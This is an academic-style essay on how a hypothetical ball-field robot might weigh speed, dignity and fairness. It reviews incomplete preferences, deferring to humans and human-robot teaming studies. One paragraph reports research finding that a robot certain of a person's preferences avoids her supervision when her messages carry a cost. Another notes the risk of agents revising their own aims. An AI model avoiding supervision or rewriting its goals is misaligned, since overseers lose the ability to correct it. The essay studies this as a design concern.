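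The simulation does not answer Wang's concern about what people mean when they return two options. They might be unable to tell two similar values apart, which Benavoli and colleagues model separately as a "limit of discernibility". In principle, choices can sometimes distinguish this from incomplete preferences. Suppose the designer cannot choose between asking and any of three versions of helping, each of which she finds noticeably better than the last. This could not happen if she used a single scale and only missed small differences, because the best and worst versions would be too far apart for asking to be indistinguishable from both. It can easily happen if she has several utilities. The pattern would still not rule out that she has one true set of weights and doesn't know what it is, so Wang is right that behaviour alone cannot exclude ignorance. But identifying incomplete preferences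 is more a problem of evidence than a barrier built into optimisation.

### Can circumstances exploit an undecided robot?

Defenders of completeness also object that a chooser with incomplete preferences seems open to a money pump. In a money pump, a trader offers someone a series of exchanges that each seem acceptable but together leave her with what she had at the start, minus some money.

Suppose Walter is about to help at once and finish in 3 minutes 48 seconds. Oscar's captain suggests asking first, which takes five minutes. The panel disagrees, so Walter may switch. The captain then suggests helping in four minutes. The panel disagrees again, so Walter may switch again. Its new plan takes 12 seconds longer than the original with no benefit, and both sets of weights rank it lower. Walter could then switch to asking in 5 minutes 12 seconds, then to helping in 4 minutes 12 seconds, and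 so on. With either set of weights alone, Walter would have refused one of the first two switches.

The same can happen in practice without a scheming captain, for example when balls roll about and Oscar moves around the field. Winfield's rescue robot lost time in a similar way by dithering.

One reply is that the money pump shows only that Walter may make the switches that lead to a sure loss. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a reason to make every exchange, but Walter has no reason to switch and could keep its plan. Critics answer that rational preferences should not even permit a sure loss.

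A stronger reply is to have the robot remember the options it has turned down. Walter could then refuse any option that is worse than one of these under every permitted set of weights. It would reject helping in four minutes, because it gave up the chance to help in 3 minutes 48 seconds. The rule takes little computation, but two robots with identical options may act differently because one of them once had a faster plan. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let a lost opportunity affect a decision.

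Incomplete preferences can also be consistent in a way that the money pump example doesn't show. Benavoli and colleagues require that shortlisting some of the options, then adding the rest and shortlisting again, gives the same list as considering all the options together. Both of their rules for several utilities meet this condition. If Walter has faster help and asking on its shortlist, adding ordinary help doesn't change the list, because faster help beats it. The loss from the money pump occurs only when the robot picks one option and forgets the others.

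Walter could also choose one permitted set of weights at the start of each shift and keep to it throughout. Nobody could then lead it through a series of choices that leaves it worse off, but during the shift it would act exactly like a robot with a single scale. Defending this policy means accepting that actions should fit together over time, which a defender of completeness may see as a concession. But someone who accepts that can still think another set of weights would have been just as good.

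### Ask a person

Once Walter has found a hard choice, it can let a person decide. Chang recommends that machines in general stop and wait for human input in such cases. Laitinen and Sahlgren describe a delivery robot that phones its user, but they point out that this limits the robot's autonomy. Wang objects that many systems exist because people cannot decide fast enough. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous.

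Delay can also change the choice. Suppose Walter calls the organisers and Oscar stops to listen, so two minutes pass without progress. Helping now would finish at six minutes, just in time for the booking, while asking would finish at seven and make the next team wait a minute. Helping now scores higher under the dignity-minded weights, by 0.485 to 0.482, as it already did under the speed-minded weights. The choice is now easy because both sets of weights agree, but they agree only because the delay made both options worse.

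If Walter consults Oscar instead, it has already chosen "Ask first". A robot can't hand a decision to someone neutrally when consulting that person is one of the options. The designer has to settle this case beforehand, for instance by adopting the permission norm.

Whether a robot defers to a person depends on what it believes about her. Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a robot can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or let a human decide. They show that a rational person who must choose between options she finds incomparable may weigh her objectives differently on different occasions, and pick asking one day and helping the next. She looks error-prone to a robot that expects her to have a single utility. If the robot is also certain about what she wants, it never defers to her. If she can reply that neither option is better, deferring to her is never clearly worse than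 the robot's other actions. The robot still might not defer, because it may also be left undecided.

The same paper covers the case where sending information to the robot carries a penalty. A robot that is certain of the person's preferences then avoids her supervision even if she is perfectly rational. A designer who wants Walter to keep consulting people should therefore not train it to treat every message from them as a waste of time.

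Oscar has a good claim to decide how Walter treats him, but no special right to give away the next team's time. That team has not arrived yet, so it cannot speak for itself. Walter could let Oscar decide between asking and helping, since neither makes the next team wait, and accept "leave me to it" only if the organisers have agreed to the three-minute delay. The organisers are imperfect representatives of the next team, because they may care more about the booking fee than about the players' evening, but they can set a policy in advance and answer complaints about it.

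Roel Dobbe, Thomas Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz argue for wider participation of this kind in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In their view, mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as safe or ethical behaviour in a contested setting, so developers need to deliberate with the people affected and give them ways to report problems. This protects bystanders as a group, and it happens before the robot starts work, when delay does the least harm. However, Walter cannot learn from it what this particular team would say today.

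### Pick at random

If nobody can answer in time, the robot can choose. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest, without fully endorsing it, that a robot could treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough and toss a coin. Random choice is fast, takes little effort, and can be fair. If the hard choice is between burdening Oscar and burdening the next team, a coin toss gives each the same chance of being spared, while a fixed rule burdens the same side every time.

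Philosophers disagree about whether picking is appropriate. According to Wang, Chang thinks there is always something wrong with picking between options that are on a par, even holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose a holiday but thinks Sartre's student should not have tossed one. On Wang's view, whether a coin toss is acceptable depends on the importance of the choice as well as its structure, and a panel of weights measures only the structure. Walter would need a further test, such as whether anyone could suffer lasting harm.

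Wang also notes that randomising breaks the link between an agent's internal states and its actions, which partly releases the agent from responsibility. This matters little for Walter as long as the designer remains responsible for installing the coin. The designer also has to decide how often Walter tosses it. One toss per match keeps the choice impartial and, unlike a toss for every ball, lets Oscar adjust to the result.

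### Let the robot revise its aims

People sometimes form a new preference while making a hard choice. Sartre's student might think about what kind of son and citizen he wants to be and come to care more about the war. Wang uses the word "resolve" only for this process. A coin toss does not count, because the person who tosses it still has no preference. Deleting one of Walter's two sets of weights would not count either, although it would produce a clear answer.

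Some programs already change their own reward models to a limited extent. Wang argues that they do so under learning procedures that people designed for their own purposes, and that no known technology lets an agent reconsider its aims as a person does. Wang treats this as a fact about current systems and admits that it is hard to prove. Laitinen and Sahlgren's objection would apply even if Walter rewrote its own weights after long calculation. The new weights would not give anyone a reason to accept the result, because Walter has no authority to create such a reason.

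Wang gives one tentative argument for building such agents. If people ever hold AI agents responsible for their choices, those agents will need to resolve hard choices themselves, since an agent that picks at random bears little responsibility for its pick. But most philosophers doubt that AI agents can be responsible, and the risks are easier to see. An agent that can revise its aims may revise them in ways nobody wants, and its behaviour becomes harder to explain. People may also want to make certain trade-offs themselves, however capable the machine. Wang lists these considerations without reaching a verdict.

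With a robot like Walter, the risk falls more heavily on the visiting teams waiting at the gate. Walter would work with Oscar every day but meet each team only once, so the teams would have less chance to influence how it revises its aims.

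## Do people trade these objectives at a stable rate?

Algorithms that learn weights from people's choices assume that those choices follow a regular pattern. If Oscar and the people who book the field trade minutes against dignity at a consistent rate, Walter can learn that rate. If they don't, the weights it learns may depend mostly on which questions it happened to ask.

Each position leads to a different expectation about how people choose:

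| Position | Expected pattern in people's choices |
|---|---|
| One scale with fixed weights | The same rate of exchange in every setting |
| One scale with weights that depend on context | Different rates in different settings, but a regular pattern within each |
| Rankings and limits | No trading of a protected objective below some minimum, whatever the compensation |
| Social norms | Choices follow the type of situation and hardly respond to the amounts |
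| Votes between objectives | Choices respond to which option is better on each objective, but not to how much better |
| Hard choices | For some pairs, people hesitate or change their answer, and a small improvement does not settle it |

These positions mainly concern what a robot should do, so they could still be right even if people behave differently. A tired or embarrassed person, for example, may choose badly by her own standards. But a designer who wants Walter to take its weights from people needs to know which pattern their choices follow.

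### Trading lives in an imaginary war

The best evidence for consistent trade-offs comes from *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022), a study that asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it is certain to win. The country can fight the opposing army, bomb the enemy's cities, or do some of each. Bombing kills civilians but ends the war sooner, which saves soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers die if there is no bombing, and killing 4 million civilians saves them all. Participants could also choose a point in between, such as 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers dead. The researchers asked them for the answer that felt morally right.

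Every participant answered the same 21 scenarios twice, with a different story each time. Across the scenarios, 2 to 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. In the basic story, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

The researchers checked the answers against the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences, or GARP. The test relies on two inferences: that someone who picks an option considers it at least as good as the others on offer, and that an option is better if it saves more people of one group and no fewer of the other. A person violates GARP if these inferences together imply that one option is both better than another and no better than it.

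Two of the study's scenarios show how this can happen:

1. There are 6 million soldiers and 3 million civilians at risk. A participant saves all the soldiers and no civilians. She could have saved 2 million of each, which is better than saving 2 million civilians alone. So she ranks 6 million soldiers above 2 million civilians.
2. There are 7 million soldiers and 2 million civilians at risk. She now saves all the civilians and no soldiers. She could have saved 7 million soldiers, which is better than saving 6 million. So she ranks 2 million civilians above 6 million soldiers.

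She sacrificed civilians when each death saved two soldiers, but refused when each death would have saved three and a half. With 21 scenarios, many longer chains can also produce contradictions, and a participant could commit up to 152 violations. The table gives the results for the basic story and for three groups of simulated participants.

| Group | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
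|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who made compromises | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: each answer drawn from what participants chose in that scenario | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: fully consistent except for one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The figure for all participants slightly overstates consistency, because anyone who always saves every civilian, or always saves every soldier, automatically counts as consistent. The 71 per cent of participants who chose an intermediate option in at least one of the two stories provide a better test, and they were more consistent than simulated people who made a single mistake.

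### A regular pattern without a single rate

Consistent choices need not involve a constant rate of exchange. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a function to the participants' average answers, where *c* is the number of civilians who survive and *s* is the number of soldiers:

*v*(*c*, *s*) = α^(1/σ) · *c*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · *s*^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here α is the weight on civilians, and σ measures how strongly the answers respond to the number of soldiers that each civilian death saves. Under this function, one more civilian is worth (α/(1 − α) · *s*/*c*)^(1/σ) soldiers. The last column below applies this formula to cases where equal numbers of civilians and soldiers survive.

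| Story | α | σ | Soldiers worth one civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| Civilians opposed it, soldiers were conscripts | 0.61 | 1.99 | 1.25 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 1.88 | 2.09 |

The rate more than doubles from the first story to the last, although the numbers of lives at stake are the same. It also changes within a story. In the middle story, if four times as many soldiers as civilians survive, one more civilian is worth about 2.5 soldiers instead of 1.25.

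A weighted sum of lives trades soldiers for civilians at the same rate everywhere, so it would almost never select a compromise in these scenarios. It would save all the soldiers when few enough civilians would die for each soldier saved, and all the civilians otherwise. The compromises are therefore evidence against a plain weighted sum, for the same reason that no weights could select the compromise between speed and dignity in the earlier example. But the fitted function describes an average. People who each switch between the extremes at a different rate would also produce a smooth average, so the function may not describe any one participant.

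The change of story affected the judgements of 78 per cent of participants, and 92 per cent of them still committed seven or fewer violations within each story. These participants mostly shifted in the expected direction, accepting more deaths among people who had chosen to take part. Weights adapted to context would produce this pattern. Walter could learn such weights, but a model fitted to one setting would give wrong answers in another unless it accounted for the features of the setting that mattered.

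### What consistency leaves open

The results are compatible with several views of value. A function that fits someone's choices gives her ranking of the options, and many different functions give the same ranking. Such a function does not measure how much better one outcome is than another, so it does not supply a common unit. Some people also pass the test without trading the objectives at all. For example, a participant who always puts civilians first, and considers soldiers only to break ties, never contradicts herself.

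Always going halfway, saving half the civilians and half the soldiers, would produce consistent compromises if the researchers had not rounded the options to whole millions, although Guzmán and colleagues argue that no inflexible rule can. Someone who follows this rule chooses exactly as if she were maximising the number of civilians saved multiplied by the number of soldiers saved, so her choices would be consistent even if she never compared the worth of a civilian and a soldier. The rule cannot explain all the results, because on average participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers.

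Participants also had to choose one option every time. A person might consider several balances between civilians and soldiers acceptable and none best. If she picks one at the start and keeps to it for 15 minutes, her answers will look like those of someone with a complete ranking.

The study also differs from the ball field case because both of its objectives are numbers of lives. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* notes that real dilemmas rarely involve clear death tolls to trade against each other. Oscar would have to judge how humiliating an offer of help is before he could weigh the humiliation against anything else.

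Guzmán and colleagues designed the study partly to test a rival theory. The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene had suggested that some moral demands, such as a ban on killing innocent people, are absolute commands that the mind cannot weigh against other aims. Greene responded that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that his theory still cannot explain why the compromises were consistent with one another. Both sides accept that people compromise, and that matters more to Walter's designer than the remaining dispute, which is mainly about how the mind produces these judgements.

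### Cadets who changed their minds

The participants in the war study answered alone. People in a team hear one another's opinions, and Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested what happens when a teammate gives advice. For three months, 62 American military cadets took part in command-and-control exercises with an adviser that gathered intelligence and checked targets. A robot with a humanlike face advised 41 of them, and a person advised the other 21. Each cadet then faced one version of the war dilemma, with five options:

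| Option | Total deaths, approximately |
|---|---|
| 1. Save all civilians and no soldiers | 6 million |
| 2. Save most civilians, lose most soldiers | 6 million |
| 3. Balance the losses | 5 million |
| 4. Save most soldiers, lose most civilians | 5 million |
| 5. Save all soldiers and no civilians | 4 million |

The cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and they chose again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

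After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, mostly toward fewer total deaths. The proportion was almost the same whether the recommendation came from the robot (20 of 41) or the human (10 of 21). Twenty-eight of the 30 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer.

An algorithm that learned from the second answers would have given total deaths too much weight for many of these cadets, and would have needed correcting after one more message. This is a particular problem for a robot that learns from its own teammates. If Walter recommends quick help and then asks Oscar how much he values speed, Oscar's answer may partly reflect Walter's advice.

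But the cadets' answers did follow a pattern. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with the option they first chose, and nearly all the others ended with one that favored civilians more. The options may explain some of that movement. Options 1 and 2 have about the same total deaths, but fewer civilians die under option 1. A cadet who switched from 2 to 1 may have noticed this when the second recommendation drew attention to civilians, without giving civilian lives any more weight than before.

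The study cannot show how much of the change was due to advice, because no group of cadets answered three times without it. Everyone received the recommendations in the same order, so the second could have been more persuasive because it came last or because it matched what most cadets already believed. With only one scenario, the researchers could not test each cadet's choices for consistency, as GARP does. They also acknowledge that the cadets had training in ethics, and that a changed answer might show a change in values or just the influence of a trusted adviser.

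Simple obedience is unlikely to be the main cause, judging by the cadets' explanations. *Robots in the moral loop* reports that at most 8 per cent of the responses at either stage said the cadet was just following the adviser. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". Yet the robot's first recommendation swayed about the same proportion of its cadets as the human's did, although the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

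### Asking the same person again

Researchers must repeat a question to tell whether a rate is stable or temporary. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) observe in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* that surveys of moral preferences usually question each participant only once. This is reasonable if the answers stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, but one survey cannot show that they do.

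*Moral Change or Noise?*, a study of choices about which patient should receive a kidney, distinguishes legitimate changes in moral reasoning from changes due to inattention or bias. If Oscar learns that the next team consists of children who have only an hour to play, he may sensibly give more weight to their waiting time. An algorithm that averages his old and new answers would match neither view.

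*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, a 2025 interview study on kidney allocation, casts doubt on whether people have stable preferences and well-defined utility functions in moral matters at all. Some participants changed opinions they had expressed earlier in the study.

### Values that people refuse to sell

People sometimes refuse to trade at all. A taboo trade-off sets something a person regards as protected, such as a life or a friendship, against something ordinary, usually money. The cadet study cites work from 2000 by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues on comparisons that people resist making explicitly. According to *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making*, people who see a decision as moral generally avoid trading because they want to think of themselves as moral.

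The war dilemma is painful but not taboo in this sense, since it sets lives against lives. Participants might have refused to answer if the researchers had asked how many dollars a civilian was worth, so their willingness to compromise does not show that they would trade every protected value against every ordinary one. Whether Walter's trade-off seems taboo depends on how it is described. "Three minutes against Oscar's dignity" sounds taboo, while "keeping a promise to the next team against Oscar's dignity" sets one obligation against another.

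Oscar might refuse because he ranks dignity strictly above money, or he might refuse only when the humiliation is serious. The second attitude fits a proposal in *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* to treat a moral obligation as a threshold. Gains elsewhere cannot make up for falling below the threshold, but people may trade above it. Oscar might also object more to the offer than to the exchange, because being paid £5 to put up with a humiliation could humiliate him further. The payment would then change the humiliation it is supposed to measure. Yet he might happily accept brisk, unrequested help when he has a train to catch.

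A learning algorithm that cannot record a refusal will treat it as a very high price. If Oscar turns down every sum up to £1,000, the algorithm gives dignity an enormous weight and may infer, though he never said so, that the slightest embarrassment outweighs an hour of waiting.

*Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* criticises two common ways of measuring how people rank moral values such as loyalty and fairness. Some researchers ask how much money someone would need to violate a value, and others compare scores on separate parts of a questionnaire. The person doesn't choose directly between two values in either case. A designer who wants to know how Oscar weighs his dignity against the next team's booking should ask him to choose between them, without bringing in money.

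### What a forced choice hides

Even a direct question can mislead if it allows only two answers. Suppose a screen shows "Ask first" and "Help at once", and Oscar clicks "Ask first". As in Wang's example of the two holidays, he may prefer it, be indifferent, or find the choice hard and have picked one to get to the next question.

Benavoli and colleagues note that developers of language models usually collect preferences by forced choice. A person sees two answers from the model and has to say which is better, even if she finds them incomparable. Her choice then goes into the data as a preference like any other. The developers train a reward model on this data and use it to train the language model further.

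Repeating the question helps, but it can't establish that Oscar is indifferent. If he picks ordinary help and asking equally often, the Bradley–Terry model assigns them equal utility, whether or not he is truly indifferent between them. The small-improvement test can check whether that equality holds in his other choices. Suppose he chooses faster help over ordinary help 95 per cent of the time. Under the model, he should also choose faster help over asking 95 per cent of the time. If he does so only 60 per cent of the time, the model doesn't describe his choices correctly.

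The improvement has to be large enough to detect. If it raised the rate only from 50 to 55 per cent, a researcher would need about 1,560 answers to each version of the question for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance. Few people would answer that many questions, and their preferences might change before they finished.

A defender of the single scale can also explain a result of 60 per cent. Oscar may have one true ranking but make more mistakes when the comparison is harder, and comparing speed with dignity is harder than seeing that faster help is better when all else is equal. Repeated choices and small improvements alone cannot rule out this explanation.

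### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would add a third answer that costs something. Participants would do Oscar's job beside a real robot, so that they experienced the delay and the help instead of imagining them:

1. For each participant, the researchers vary the time that asking takes until she picks "Ask first" and "Help at once" about equally often.
2. They repeat this pair on several days, without any advice from the robot.
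3. They improve each option in turn, by an amount that she reliably notices when she compares it with the original.
4. In some rounds, she can pay a few pence to defer. Sometimes this buys information, such as whether the next team is running late. At other times it only buys more time to think.
5. They repeat the procedure with the field booked and with it free, and use her choices in some settings to predict her choices in others.

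The explanations lead to different results:

| Explanation | Same pair on several days | One option noticeably improved | Paying to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Either option | She nearly always picks the improved one | Never |
| One ranking, but missing information | Changes with her guesses | May not settle the choice | For information, which then settles it |
| One ranking, but errors in hard comparisons | Either option | Picks the improved one somewhat more often | For time to think, which makes her more consistent |
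| A hard choice | Either option, or one out of habit | Often leaves the choice open | Sometimes, but neither time nor information reliably settles it |

A participant with a clear preference would never reach the even split in the first step. Someone who refuses unrequested help no matter how much time it saves wouldn't reach it either, and the researchers could then lower the stakes to look for a threshold.

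The price of deferring has to be small, or people will pick at random to save money. Payment alone would not prove that a choice is hard, since someone might pay to avoid responsibility for an answer she already has. Stronger evidence would be a person who pays, takes the time or the information, and still switches between options she can describe accurately. Even that result would not distinguish Chang's parity from Raz's incomparability, because both allow the same choices.

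## How the objectives interact in real teams

In his figures, Walter assumes that quick, unrequested help takes away some of Oscar's dignity. Wilson and colleagues regard their four priorities as mostly independent of one another. Researchers can test such assumptions by changing how a robot behaves and measuring the effect on several objectives at once. If a change makes the team both faster and happier, the designer can approve it without an exchange rate between speed and mood, which she needs only when one improves and the other gets worse.

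A weighted sum also assumes another kind of independence, that a minute saved is equally valuable whether Oscar is proud or humiliated. To test this, researchers would have to vary speed and dignity separately and check whether their benefits are additive. Most experiments on human-robot teams address the simpler question of which objectives rise and fall together.

### Measuring help in minutes

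Speed is the easiest objective to measure. Freedman, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, define a robot's helpfulness as the cost of a job when the person works alone minus the cost when the two work together:

*H* = cost(person alone) − cost(team).

Dividing *H* by the cost of working alone gives the relative helpfulness. In their example, baking a blueberry pie takes a person nine steps alone and six with a robot that preheats the oven and fetches supplies, so the robot's relative helpfulness is 3/9, or 33 per cent. Oscar needs nine minutes on his own, which gives these scores for Walter:

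| Walter's action | Minutes to finish | Helpfulness | Relative helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help at once | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| Ask first | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| Leave Oscar to it | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Ask repeatedly until he answers | 10 | −1 | −11% |

The robot can also minimize something other than time, such as the person's effort. But if only Oscar's effort counts, the most helpful robot does everything. Freedman and colleagues warn that such a robot would act like a lackey and encourage its partner to be lazy. They suggest penalizing inactivity too, so that the robot scores best when both partners work. This might keep Oscar busy, but the score still wouldn't reflect whether he wanted any help.

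### Who should assign the work?

A robot that draws up the schedule may save time but leave people with less say. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, studied this conflict in experiments with human-robot and human-only teams. In a 2014 conference version, Gombolay and colleagues had predicted that workers with partial authority over the schedule would be both highly efficient and willing to work with robots. They found that an autonomous robot could outperform a worker. According to Freedman and colleagues, people were also content to give up control over scheduling and roles if this made the team more efficient. On that evidence, efficiency and satisfaction can support each other.

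In a more recent experiment, by contrast, only one participant preferred the version in which the robot alone decided how to divide the work. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people and a robot assembled tangrams, puzzles in which flat pieces form a picture. The robot based its decisions on the constraints of the task and the distance between the person's hand and the pieces. In the other version, participants could influence the division of work by voice. Another participant wrote, "I liked directing the robot".

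The participants lost both control and understanding, so the experiment cannot show which of the two they missed. Everyone recognised that voice commands influenced the robot, but only 31 per cent worked out what the robot based its own decisions on. The one person who preferred the robot to decide for itself trusted it to be optimising the collaboration, despite not understanding how. A third version, in which the robot decides but explains its choices, would help to separate the effect of losing control from that of losing understanding. The task may also matter, since choosing the pieces is part of the fun of a puzzle, whereas scheduling a production line may be a chore.

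The tangram results are also weak evidence about efficiency. When the robot made the decisions, it set the pace and the task ended after a fixed number of its actions, so completion times hardly varied.

People may care more about which decisions they keep than about how many. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) compared all four ways of dividing control of position and force between a person and a robot in a shared physical task. Judging by the reported statistics, the study had 26 participants. The table shows their average ratings of usefulness and median ratings of their own autonomy.

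| Position | Force | Usefulness (−2 to 2) | Person's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 0.18 | 20.5 |
| Person | Robot | 1.04 | 18.5 |
| Robot | Person | −0.01 | 6.5 |
| Robot | Robot | 0.66 | 4.5 |

When the robot controlled only force, people lost little autonomy and gave the highest usefulness rating, although the lead over full robot control was not statistically significant. Satisfaction, also rated from −2 to 2, averaged 0.94 with this division and 0.52 when the robot controlled everything. It fell to −0.62 when the robot controlled position and the person controlled only force, even though this division gave people slightly more autonomy than full robot control.

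If Walter picks up the easy balls and leaves Oscar the ones under the benches, Oscar keeps some of his job but may like it less. A robot that protects his dignity by leaving him something to do must also consider whether the work is worth doing.

### Do people prefer fast robot teams?

Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, compared the appeal of a robot team with its speed. They simulated ten small robots that had to find a hidden target area in a square arena and all reach it as quickly as possible. A robot that found the target spent a set time telling its neighbours where it was, then went there itself. They varied this sharing time, the robots' speed and the distance the robots kept from one another. Using five levels of each gave 125 different teams, which took between 13 and 103 seconds to complete the task.

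Ninety people watched online. Each rated 15 of the teams for warmth (how friendly, approachable or cooperative they seemed), for competence, and as potential teammates. The researchers then estimated how strongly each factor predicted preference when the other two stayed the same. The coefficients show how much the preference rating rose when a factor increased by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values vary:

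| Factor | Rise in preference |
|---|---|
| Competence | 0.92 |
| Warmth | 0.74 |
| Task performance (faster finish) | 0.12 |

Miyauchi and colleagues conclude that people preferred warm and competent teams to the fastest ones. The gap is large, but the way the variables were measured favours warmth and competence over speed. The same person rated warmth, competence and preference one after another, so a general liking for a team could raise all three ratings but could not affect finishing time, which came from the simulator.

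Holding competence constant also leaves out part of the effect of speed, since finishing quickly may make a team look more competent. Suppose that improving performance by one standard deviation raises perceived competence by 0.3 standard deviations. The full effect of performance on preference would then be 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.40, more than three times the published coefficient of 0.12. A designer who gave separate weights to speed and perceived competence would count part of the benefit of speed twice.

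Sharing the target's location made a team seem warmer and also helped with the task. Sixteen seconds of sharing, compared with none, raised warmth ratings by about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale, and viewers described robots that shared as helping one another. Increasing the distance between robots from 4 to 36 centimetres raised competence ratings by about 0.6 points, perhaps because a spread-out team seems to search better. The speed of individual robots affected neither rating. Walter might likewise seem friendlier if it told Oscar where the last balls were, and this could also save time.

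In a second study, 16 people came to the laboratory and each steered one of the ten robots through 20 rounds. They distinguished warmth from competence in a way that general liking cannot explain. The teams that online viewers had found competent but cold averaged 3.90 for warmth and 5.09 for competence, while those that viewers had found warm but less competent averaged 5.18 for warmth and 4.30 for competence.

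However, these 16 people rated a sense of joint effort rather than which team they preferred, so the coefficients describe only people who watched. They also rated the best-liked teams lower than the viewers had, and the least-liked teams higher. Miyauchi and colleagues think that taking part changed their perceptions, but chance could also explain the difference. Each team's original score came from only about 11 viewers, and a team with an extreme score from so few people will usually score closer to the average when others rate it.

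### Clear roles and fair shares

*Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (Habibian and Losey, 2022) studied how robots could encourage a person to join in a task much like Walter's, clearing tennis balls from a table. The experiment compared watching with taking part. Habibian and Losey expected people to want a fair share of the work and a legible role, meaning one they can infer from what the robots do.

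Suppose two balls remain, A and B, and Oscar should take whichever one Walter leaves. In the paper's model, an observer assumes that a robot tends to move towards its target. With no earlier expectation, the probability that Walter is going for A after one step is

*P*(A) = e^(−*d*ₐ) / (e^(−*d*ₐ) + e^(−*d*ᵦ)),

where *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ are Walter's distances from A and B. If Walter is three metres from both, the probability is 0.5 and Oscar cannot tell which ball to take. If it is two metres from A and four from B, the probability is 0.88. A legible team chooses the division of work and the movements that make its plan as clear as possible, even if the job takes longer.

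Habibian and Losey tested two definitions of fairness. Equality of allocation gives each teammate the same number of tasks, and equality of effort has everyone travel the same distance. Online participants watched simulated teams in a pursuit game and a cooking game. The 11 in-person participants cleared balls with two robot arms.

| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Watching: legible or efficient | 50 online | Legible team preferred in both games (111 of 150 choices in the pursuit game) |
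| Watching: fair and legible, or only legible | 50 online | 77% chose equal tasks in the cooking game; 47% chose equal distances in the pursuit game, no significant difference |
| Playing: legible or efficient | 11 in person | Legible team rated higher in all four pairs, significantly in three |
| Playing: fair and legible, or only legible | The same 11 | Fair team rated higher under both definitions |

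When people watched, fairness mattered only in the cooking game. Habibian and Losey suggest that unequal distances bother people less when they don't have to cover the distance themselves. But the definition of fairness changed with the game, so the game itself could explain the difference.

The fair team always gave players less work, and a preference for less work could also explain their result. It asked them to fetch the closest ball or pick up just one, while the unfair team asked them to fetch the farthest ball or pick up two. With three balls and three teammates, taking none is as unequal as taking two, since both are one away from an equal share. If people also disliked a team that left them nothing to do, that would be much better evidence that they want fairness. Having nothing to do is also close to Oscar's situation when Walter takes over.

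The experiments also do not show that clear roles have to slow a team down. To isolate the effect of legibility, the researchers chose efficient teams that were not legible. Some efficient plans may also be clear, and a designer should look for those before giving up speed. Participants identified their roles more accurately with legible teams, but not significantly faster.

The two ideas of fairness can conflict on the ball field. If Walter and Oscar started with the same number of balls, equality of allocation is a reason for each to finish his own. But equality of effort is a reason for Walter to keep working until Oscar is done, if effort is measured in minutes of work instead of distance. Earlier research on minimum shares found that fairness affects trust, but Walter's designer still has to know which kind of fairness Oscar expects.

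### Help that nobody requested

Oscar's dignity depends partly on who starts the help. Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016), in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, built a robot that could follow and perform table-top tasks with a person, and compared three models of when it should take the initiative. Freedman and colleagues report that, in a related 2017 study by Baraglia and others, people liked having some control over when the robot helped but also liked it to offer help more proactively. The permission norm gives Oscar both, because Walter offers help and Oscar decides whether to accept.

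A preference for control does not measure dignity, however, because someone may want control for other reasons, such as the robot's poor timing or the enjoyment of giving orders. A person may also welcome unrequested help on a dull job but feel humiliated by the same help in front of spectators. To study dignity, researchers would have to vary the threat to it while keeping the help the same. For instance, the robot could give one group a practical reason for helping ("the next team is here") and another group a reason about their ability ("you are slow"). Both groups would save the same amount of time, so time saved could not explain any difference in how they felt.

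*Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts* (Mott, 2024) treats harm to dignity as a risk that designers should reduce. The dissertation concerns situations where a robot's response can do social or emotional damage, such as when a teammate asks it to cheat or makes a sexist remark. Ignoring the request or remark can also do harm, because the robot can seem to condone it. On this approach, a designer looks for ways the robot might harm someone's dignity instead of trying to maximize dignity. This fits treating dignity as a limit on the robot's behavior better than giving it a weight against other objectives.

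In the experiments on unethical commands, participants rated a robot's replies for qualities such as politeness, effectiveness and appropriateness. These ratings can reveal a tactless reply before anyone installs the robot, but they don't measure how the reply affects the person being helped. Oscar may feel embarrassed by an offer of help that an onlooker finds polite.

Mott also notes that people often expect a robot to have less social power than a human in the same role. This could make Oscar accept Walter's help as easily as he would use a wheelbarrow, or it could make falling behind a machine feel worse to him than falling behind a colleague.

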